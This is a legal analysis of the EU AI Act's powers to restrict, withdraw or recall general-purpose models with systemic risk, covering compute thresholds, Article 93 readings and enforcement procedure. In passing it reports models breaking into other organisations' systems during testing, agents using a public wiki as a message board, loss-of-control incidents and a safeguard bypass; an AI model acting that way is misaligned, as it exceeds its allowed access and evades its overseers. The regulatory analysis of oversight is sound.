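# EU AI Act powers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

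## What is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and who supervises it?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts have begun to apply in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can write, translate, program and do many other tasks, and can be built into many products. The most capable are classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and their developers have extra safety duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the chapter. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developers and, under Article 93, to have a model restricted, withdrawn from the EU market or recalled.

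### Models and the products built on them

Under the Act, a model is separate from the products that contain it. OpenAI's GPT models, for example, are general-purpose AI models. They consist of weights, the numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. Other firms pay to use these models through a programming interface and build them into their own software. ChatGPT is an AI system, which adds a chat window, user accounts, filters and standing instructions to one of the models. OpenAI has duties for both, and a fault in one need not be a fault in the other. A missing age check is a defect of ChatGPT, while an ability to help someone design a pathogen belongs to the model and can turn up in any product that another firm builds on it.

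*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definitions. The Digital Omnibus is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act from 27 July 2026. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

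Developers cannot measure "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a rough test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Floating-point operations are elementary calculations with decimal numbers, and their total is the usual measure of the computing, or "compute", used in training. The figure of 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a large dataset. There are exceptions, such as a model that can only transcribe speech, which does not count even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the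 Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Nearly all the duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. This happens only once, but the provider may go on making the model available for years.

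The rules apply however a model reaches the EU market and wherever its provider is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways to place a model on the market, so OpenAI would do this by putting a new model into ChatGPT for European users, even if it never sold separate access. A provider in California has the same duties as one in Paris, and must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model usually does not become a provider of it. The Commission interprets the rules as making the firm a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

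### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, threats to fundamental rights, humans losing control of a model, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

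The definition is relative, because the bar for "most advanced" rises as the best models improve. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that the definition does not set a fixed level of capability. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. On this view, the category is more a stand-in for what nobody yet knows about these models than a concrete threshold for intervention. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but in practice classification depends mostly on a concrete number. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

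### Working out the compute

The simplest of the Commission's two methods multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the share of that peak which the chips reach on average. Take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 30 days. The guidelines put the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, and assume 50% utilisation in their own examples. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds. The total is

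10,000 × 2,592,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25

which is over the line. The run would cross it during the twenty-fourth day. With 100,000 chips it would take less than two and a half days. For comparison, one of the billion-parameter models in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or 6.5 × 10^23 operations, about a fifteenth of the threshold.

The other method, which works for many large language models, estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, the estimate is also about 1.3 × 10^25.

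The compute total is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning as well as the main training run. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another. A distilled model can therefore inherit much of its parent's ability with a fraction of the counted compute and stay under 10^25. The estimate may also be off by 30%, so the true figure behind a reported 1.3 × 10^25 could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.7 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold.

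The threshold dates from 2023 and now looks low. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without reopening the whole text. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Digital Omnibus did not change the figure, and the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gave 10^25 in late November. If the threshold stays there, a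 class meant for the most advanced models will include many that are well behind the leaders, and providers will have to argue for exclusion case by case.

### Notifying the Commission, and disputing the label

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will. Providers usually know that a model will meet the threshold before it does. They reserve chips before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. The company in the example, with 10,000 chips reserved for a month, knows before the first day that it will pass 10^25, so its two weeks may end before the model reaches the threshold. If the estimate is below that level, the developer must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if a later forecast reaches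 the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how it reached that figure.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but it bears the burden of proof. The most natural argument is that the model is less capable than the leading models despite the large amount of compute it used. The evidence would be benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duty to reduce systemic risk, which presupposes that the risk exists. The duties for models with systemic risk apply while the Commission considers the arguments and end only when it tells the provider that it accepts them. The Commission can reverse its acceptance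 if the facts change or if the provider's information proves to have been substantially wrong or incomplete.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it falls below the compute threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. This is the obvious way to cover the distilled model described above. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific advisers. It may also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required, and can fine that provider. If the Commission designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

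### What the provider has to do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
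- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission. Those offering free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

Under Article 54, a provider's authorised representative keeps the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and can receive the AI Office's questions in the provider's place. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives the Commission, which supervises mostly foreign companies, a useful contact in the EU.

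Article 55 adds duties specific to systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate EU-level systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

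These standards are broad, and Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much or which tests are enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to supply this detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to a Commission consultation text reproduced by the think tank Open Future (2025). They submitted it to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

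Commitment 8 of the code of practice, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, illustrates the code's level of detail. A signatory must allocate four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. This still left room for doubt, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, is entirely about how to interpret that commitment.

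Signing the code is voluntary. A provider may rely on it to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55 until a harmonised European standard replaces it. A provider that complies with such a standard would be legally presumed to conform. A provider that does not sign the code must show another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

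### The supervisors

The European Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers. Its AI Office supervises them, and Article 3 treats references to the Office as references to the Commission, so the two are legally the same body. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts recruited by the Commission, advises the AI Office and national authorities and can alert the Office to systemic risks. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market and can order unsafe or unlawful ones to be corrected or removed. However, the AI Office itself supervises many systems made by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT.

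The AI Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The panel adds expertise, but its members are advisers, and most have university posts. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

### When the rules apply

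| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For a year, providers had duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. Soon after those powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and later, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

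The 2027 deadline may also apply to some models released after August 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it acquires its general abilities, and anything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. A version released under a new name in 2026 could therefore keep the 2027 deadline if it descends from a pre-training run whose first product was on sale in the EU before August 2025. A model from a newer pre-training run has no such grace period.

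## When may the Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and what would that mean?

The power to take a model off the EU market is one item in a short list. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, the Commission may request providers, "where necessary and appropriate", to

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
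- (b) mitigate risks, if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- (c) restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw the model or recall it.

The Digital Omnibus left the list unchanged. Under the Act, the Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine a provider that does not comply.

Limb (c) contains no condition of its own, and it has few counterparts anywhere. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company frameworks, and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything. Limb (c) was the only binding provision that applied to a general-purpose model rather than a product or service.

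### Compliance and mitigation

Limb (a) covers ordinary non-compliance. If a provider has no copyright policy, has not published a summary of its training content or has failed to appoint a representative in the EU, the Commission can ask it to fix the problem, whatever the size of the model.

Limb (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The omission is odd because those duties matter most for safety. The Commission cannot easily treat them as part of Article 53, because they apply "in addition to the obligations listed in Articles 53 and 54" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). So if a company releases a frontier model without adversarial testing, the Commission can fine it for the breach but cannot use limb (a) to ask it to run the tests.

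Perhaps the legislators wanted questions of risk to go through limb (b). The standards in Article 55 are broad, and the Commission may have to test a model before it can tell whether the provider has done enough. That explanation works less well for incident reporting, where the Commission can often find a breach without testing the model. Article 53(3), which obliges every provider to cooperate with the Commission, may offer a way round the gap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs an online guide to the Act, thinks this duty can cover compliance with requested measures. The Commission could then argue that a provider which refuses to remedy a breach of Article 55 is also breaching Article 53 by failing to cooperate. That argument is strained, and a provider would probably contest it.

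Under limb (b), the Commission must first evaluate the model. *Article 92* allows it to do so to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the work and request access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Procedural Regulation for these cases, adds that this access may extend to the model's weights and the infrastructure hosting it.

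A "serious and substantiated concern" requires more than suspicion but less than proof. The Commission does not have to show that the model has harmed anyone or that the provider has broken a rule, so even a provider that has fully followed the code of practice could receive a request. But the concern must arise from the evaluation. If someone publishes a way to bypass a model's safeguards, or another government shares worrying test results, the Commission has good reason to start an evaluation but does not yet have the basis for a request under limb (b).

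### Does limb (c) need a trigger?

Limb (c) does not refer to a breach, an evaluation or a systemic risk. It also applies to "providers" in general, so read literally it covers a model with a billion parameters that barely counts as general-purpose. Limb (c) could be read as a free-standing power, which would require the Commission to show only that taking the model off the market is necessary and appropriate. It could also be read as a last resort, which the Commission can use only when it also has grounds to act under limb (a) or (b).

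Writers who describe the article for practitioners differ on whether this power depends on an earlier finding, and they don't argue for their readings. The Future of Life Institute lists restriction, withdrawal and recall as a separate power and attaches no condition to it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a set of powers "designed to escalate in sequence". It says the AI Office must first identify non-compliance or serious systemic risk, and that taking the model off the market is the most extreme of the responses then open to it.

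The wording favours a free-standing power. The legislators wrote a detailed condition into limb (b) and named specific articles in limb (a), so they could have limited limb (c) in a similar way. Reading limb (c) as free-standing also keeps it from being redundant. Withdrawing a model is itself a way to mitigate its risk, and the code of practice treats it as one. In Measure 4.2, which Perez quotes, signatories undertake to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they do not determine its systemic risks to be acceptable. If "mitigation measures" in limb (b) already include withdrawal, limb (c) adds nothing unless it applies more widely, and courts generally avoid readings that make a provision pointless. But legislators sometimes name a drastic measure separately just to make clear that it is available.

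The main evidence on the other side is Recital 164, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces it. The recital states that "compliance with the obligations should be enforceable" and lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the means of enforcement. This makes limb (c) a tool for enforcing providers' duties, which is narrower than a general power to ban models. Article 88, in the online text *EU AI Act*, fits this view because it gives the Commission powers to "supervise and enforce Chapter V", which contains those duties.

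A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a condition that the article lacks. This recital also has the same gap as Article 93, because it links mitigation measures to "identified systemic risks" but mentions withdrawal and recall without linking them to those risks.

The Act's rules on products are a stronger argument against the free-standing reading. Under Article 82, as Perez explains, if a national authority finds that a high-risk AI system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the firm responsible to remove that risk. So when the legislators wanted authorities to act against a lawful product, they wrote a separate article with its own test. It would be surprising if they had given the Commission a wider power over lawful models just by leaving out the conditions.

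The Procedural Regulation suggests that the Commission also sees a link with infringement. It allows urgent interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the market, but only on a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. If limb (c) required neither a breach nor an evaluation, the Commission could request a permanent withdrawal on weaker grounds than it needs for a temporary order.

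The argument is limited, though, because the Commission cannot use its own implementing regulation to settle the meaning of an Act of the Parliament and Council, and because that regulation lets the Commission use its Article 93 powers before it opens proceedings for a fine.

The last-resort reading also has a problem, because limb (a) omits Article 55. In the earlier example of the company that skipped adversarial testing, limb (a) does not cover the breach, and limb (b) does not apply until the Commission has evaluated the model. If limb (c) depended on one of them, the Commission could ask a small developer to withdraw a model over a missing copyright policy, but could not immediately ask a frontier developer to withdraw a model it had never tested for safety, a result that legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

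An intermediate reading avoids both difficulties. The Commission would have to tie a request under limb (c) either to a breach of any duty in Chapter V, including Article 55, or to a systemic risk that an evaluation has identified. This fits Recital 164 and Article 88, which refer to providers' obligations in general, and it does not depend on a reference to the other limbs that limb (c) does not contain. It seems the most convincing of the three readings, but the Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

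Proportionality limits the Commission whichever reading is right. Under this general principle of EU law, a measure must be suitable for its purpose, no lighter measure would achieve that purpose, and the burden must not be excessive. The first two tests are close to "necessary and appropriate". They do not set a condition for using the power where the Act lacks one, but they push the Commission towards the mildest measure that works. It would have to explain why better safeguards would not be enough before asking for a restriction, and why a restriction would not be enough before asking for a withdrawal.

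If a provider has no copyright policy, the Commission's obvious first step is to ask for one. Withdrawal might become defensible if the provider refuses for a long time. The Act already takes this approach to products. As Perez notes, Article 83 requires national authorities to restrict, prohibit or recall an AI system if a formal defect persists, even one as minor as a missing CE marking, the label that declares conformity with EU rules.

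The choice of reading matters most when the Commission needs to act quickly. Suppose researchers publish a way to make a model help with building a pathogen, and the provider can show that it tested the model thoroughly before release. If the power is free-standing, the Commission could request withdrawal that day. On the last-resort reading, it would have to evaluate the model first. On the intermediate reading, it could act sooner only by arguing that the provider is breaching Article 55 because it now knows of a serious risk and has not mitigated it.

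Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Until then, the Commission would struggle to base a withdrawal of one of these models on a breach, and would need to rely on either an evaluation or a free-standing power.

Scholars have written little on this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. At launch, the commentary covered only Chapter V, so it did not include Article 93, which is in Chapter IX. Perez discusses what limb (c) can stop, but not what the Commission must show before using it.

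### Two words without a definition

In ordinary product law, a company withdraws a toaster by taking it off the shelves and recalls it by getting it back from buyers. The AI Act adapts both terms to software. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure meant to keep an AI system already in the supply chain from being supplied on the market. It defines recall as any measure meant to return a system that deployers (the people and organisations that use it) already have to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

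The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it does not say what either means for a model, although Article 93 provides for both. The meaning of restriction is clearer, because the definition of "making available on the market" includes models, as Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* shows.

The natural solution is to apply the product definitions of withdrawal and recall to models by analogy. Recall would then include disabling a model, so nobody would have to return it. Both definitions also depend on a measure's aim, so a provider that takes every reasonable step could comply even if some copies survive. This is important for models that anyone can download.

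The analogy also affects how far limb (c) extends. Perez concludes that it covers a model's availability on the market and not a system in operation. But Perez also points out that the definition of recall for AI systems extends the authorities' powers to systems already in use. If the same definition applies to models, limb (c) comes close to a power to stop a model, at least where the provider runs it on its own servers and can cut off every customer in the EU. Perez's conclusion is sounder for copies that the provider does not control.

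The provider would keep the model's weights even after a full recall, since Article 93 does not mention destroying them. It could also go on selling the model outside the EU, because the Act's definition of making available concerns the EU market. Article 93 sets no test or timetable for ending a withdrawal, so a provider that fixed the problem would have to persuade the Commission to drop its request.

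### What each measure would require

If the product definitions do carry over, the practical demands depend on who holds the copies.

| How the model reaches users | Restriction | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own interface | Serve only approved customers | Stop offering access in the EU | Cut off existing customers |
| Cloud marketplace | Limit who can buy access | Have the marketplace delist the model | Have it shut down access already sold |
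| Other firms' products | Accept no new integrations | Stop supplying product makers | Disable the model in products already in use |
| Public weights | Put conditions on downloads | Remove the official download | Ask holders to delete their copies |

A provider has the most control over a model that it serves through its own interface. Customers send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay on servers that the provider owns or rents. Withdrawing such a model has almost the same effect as recalling it, because existing customers can no longer use it once the provider stops supplying it in the EU.

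Events in the United States in June 2026 showed how quickly a model can be withdrawn. Perez recounts that Anthropic had released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected security teams and infrastructure companies. A restricted supply could look much like this. Three days after the public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 globally on 1 July, after training a filter against the bypass that had prompted the order.

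A restriction can therefore turn into a full withdrawal if the provider cannot separate the restricted users from the rest. Confining a measure to the EU would probably be easier, since online services can already block users by country, although some people would evade the block by disguising their location. Restricting a model to certain professions or purposes would be harder, because the provider would have to check who its customers are and what they are doing.

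A cloud marketplace puts another company between the provider and the user. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service. Article 93 applies to providers, and a marketplace does not become a model's provider merely by reselling it. The Commission would have to ask Anthropic, and Anthropic would have to get Amazon to act. Delisting is the clearest case of withdrawal, because it stops a model already in the supply chain from going further. Recall depends more on the provider's contract with the marketplace. If the provider has no right to end access that the marketplace has already sold, it may only be able to ask the marketplace to end it.

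Many firms' products that use another company's model send each request to the model provider over the internet, and the provider can disable all of these from its own end. Other products contain a copy of the model, on a customer's servers or on a device. The provider can stop sending updates and demand deletion under its licence, but it cannot turn those copies off unless it built in a remote switch. It also may not know how people use them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that providers of models with systemic risk typically cannot see the harms that arise in particular deployments, which would make it difficult to design a restriction aimed at one dangerous use.

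A withdrawal could badly hurt the firms that make these products, even if they had done nothing wrong. Their software might stop working overnight. They could switch to another model, but would have to adapt and test their products again, and the new model might be worse at the task. Article 93 gives them no transition period and no compensation. The procedural rights in Article 94 belong to the model's provider, so a downstream firm would have to rely mainly on its contract with that provider. The Act's best protection for the firm is indirect, through the proportionality requirement, which makes the Commission consider the burden of a measure. A sudden withdrawal would be harder to justify if, say, hospitals depended on the model. The Commission could ask for a phased withdrawal, or for a ban on new customers first.

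The Future of Life Institute thinks the rules could also apply to a provider that sells its model only outside the EU, if another firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. This would bring the model within the Commission's reach. The institute relies on Recital 97, which extends the rules to models that form part of an AI system, but accepts that its view remains unconfirmed.

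If a firm modifies a model so heavily that the firm itself becomes a provider, the Commission would need to send it a separate request. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm below the one-third compute threshold is normally not a provider. But the law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning an open model quickly had a material effect on its capabilities, even with a fairly small dataset. If such a version became dangerous, the Commission might be able to ask only the original developer, who does not control it.

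Limb (c) is weakest against models with public weights. The provider can delete the files from its pages and ask hosting sites to remove other copies, but it cannot retrieve a copy that someone has already downloaded. That person can run the model offline, change it or pass it on. The provider also cannot always withdraw permission to use the model. For example, the copyright grant in Apache 2.0, a licence that many open models use, is irrevocable under the licence's terms. The same practical problem arises with stolen weights, whose holders have no contract with the provider and no reason to cooperate.

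The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that enforcement against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open models, showed that requiring a representative in the EU helps little when the weights spread as copies of a file.

A provider in that position might argue that withdrawal is not "appropriate", because it would burden the provider without making anyone safer. That argument is strong if thousands of people already have the weights, but much weaker in the first hours after release, when removing the official download could still keep the model from most of the people who would otherwise have got it.

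## How does a case move from a first question to a formal measure?

Most cases will probably start with an informal conversation and go no further. For the rest, the AI Act gives the Commission a series of formal steps, few of them compulsory, that range from written questions to tests of the model.

| Step | Legal basis | Must the Commission take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None | No |
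| Alert from the Scientific Panel | Article 90 | No |
| Information request | Article 91 | Only before an evaluation that checks compliance |
| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 | Only before a request for mitigation under limb (b) of Article 93 |
| Structured dialogue | Articles 91, 92 and 93 | No |
| Hearing the provider | Article 94 | Yes, before any Article 93 measure, unless the case is too urgent |
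| Preliminary findings | Article 101 | Yes, before a fine |

### Informal talks

In the year before it had enforcement powers, the AI Office began holding technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. The European Commission describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. If anything, it expected to hold more of them after August 2026.

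The Act does not mention these dialogues, so it sets no deadline for answers. They are quick, and a provider can improve a weak test before anyone calls it a breach. But outsiders can't tell whether the provider is solving a problem or postponing it. Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. When journalists asked about these incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was in close contact with the companies but gave no details, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

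Before August 2026 the Commission also depended on providers' goodwill for access to models. OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported Regnier as saying that the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers started. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have helped, but Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before they took effect.

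### Alerts, complaints and incident reports

A case can also start with a warning from the Scientific Panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* states that a majority of the panel's members must vote for the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, which could take time to collect in an emergency.

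The Commission can act without an alert and does not have to act on one. If it uses its powers in response to an alert, it must first inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Ignoring an alert would still be uncomfortable, because the Commission appointed the experts who voted to issue it.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel's work, the member leading a task needs the support of only a third of the panel to ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The AI Office checks that the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

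Companies that build products on a model can report its provider through a separate channel, and people who work with providers can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The European Commission describes the public complaint tool more narrowly, as a way to report providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, so it does not obviously cover a complaint about a model alone.

The incident reports that Article 55 requires from providers are another source. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed one after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had reported promptly enough. According to Cornelißen, Regnier did say that an incident report is "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures the company plans to take.

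### Written questions

Requesting information is the least intrusive of the formal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

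More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the first requests in August 2026, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety and security, including

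- how they protect a model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, similarly says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

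Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in very close dialogue with them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. So a request in August was a sign that the Commission lacked information about a company, but it was little indication of how dangerous the company's models were. The Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. Because it was in regular contact with both, these two companies, whose models had caused the summer's most serious incidents, may have faced fewer formal questions than much smaller firms.

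Asking informally saves work for a small office, but a provider that gives a misleading answer does not risk the fines that Article 91 attaches to formal requests. If the Commission intends to rely on an answer in a later case, it would be wise to ask again formally.

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a false or misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring one. To compel a reply, it must adopt a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if the provider does not answer the first, and can fine the provider if it ignores the second too. But Article 91 does not distinguish between two kinds of request, and obliges the provider to supply the information whenever the Commission asks.

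### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board, under conditions that depend on the purpose. To check whether a provider is complying with the Act, the Office must first have gathered information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. A provider could therefore challenge such an evaluation by arguing that its written answers had already given the Office enough information.

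To investigate systemic risk, the Office can evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class without first sending a questionnaire. The European Commission's text mentions a qualified alert as a typical reason for such an evaluation but does not require one.

The Procedural Regulation requires a Commission decision demanding access to a model to specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider gives its own employees, and can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not disrupt the tests. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which is sensible because a provider that saw the test questions could train the model to pass them.

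If the Commission wants independent experts to run the tests, it can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list for later cases, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, earlier work for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider under investigation or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep the material secure.

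A provider may object to an expert, but the European Commission's rules allow it to end the appointment on that basis only if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. Finding suitable experts may be the harder problem. Many people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and Christoph considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators very small.

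### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information, seeks access to a model or requests a measure under Article 93, but it does not have to. The Act provides for this dialogue but not for the technical compliance dialogue. Before an evaluation, the Office and the provider discuss the provider's own tests, safeguards and internal procedures. Before a measure, the dialogue is closer to a negotiation, because the provider can offer commitments.

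Suppose an evaluation finds that a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. The provider might offer to add a filter, limit the model's biology functions to laboratories it has checked, and send the AI Office new test results every month. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can make these commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The provider keeps its model on the market, and the Commission gets a quick result without proving a breach. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding of infringement.

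The procedure is available only to providers of models with systemic risk, and only for commitments that reduce that risk. A provider that has no copyright policy cannot settle its case this way. It can adopt a policy, but the Commission cannot make a promise to do so binding under Article 93(3).

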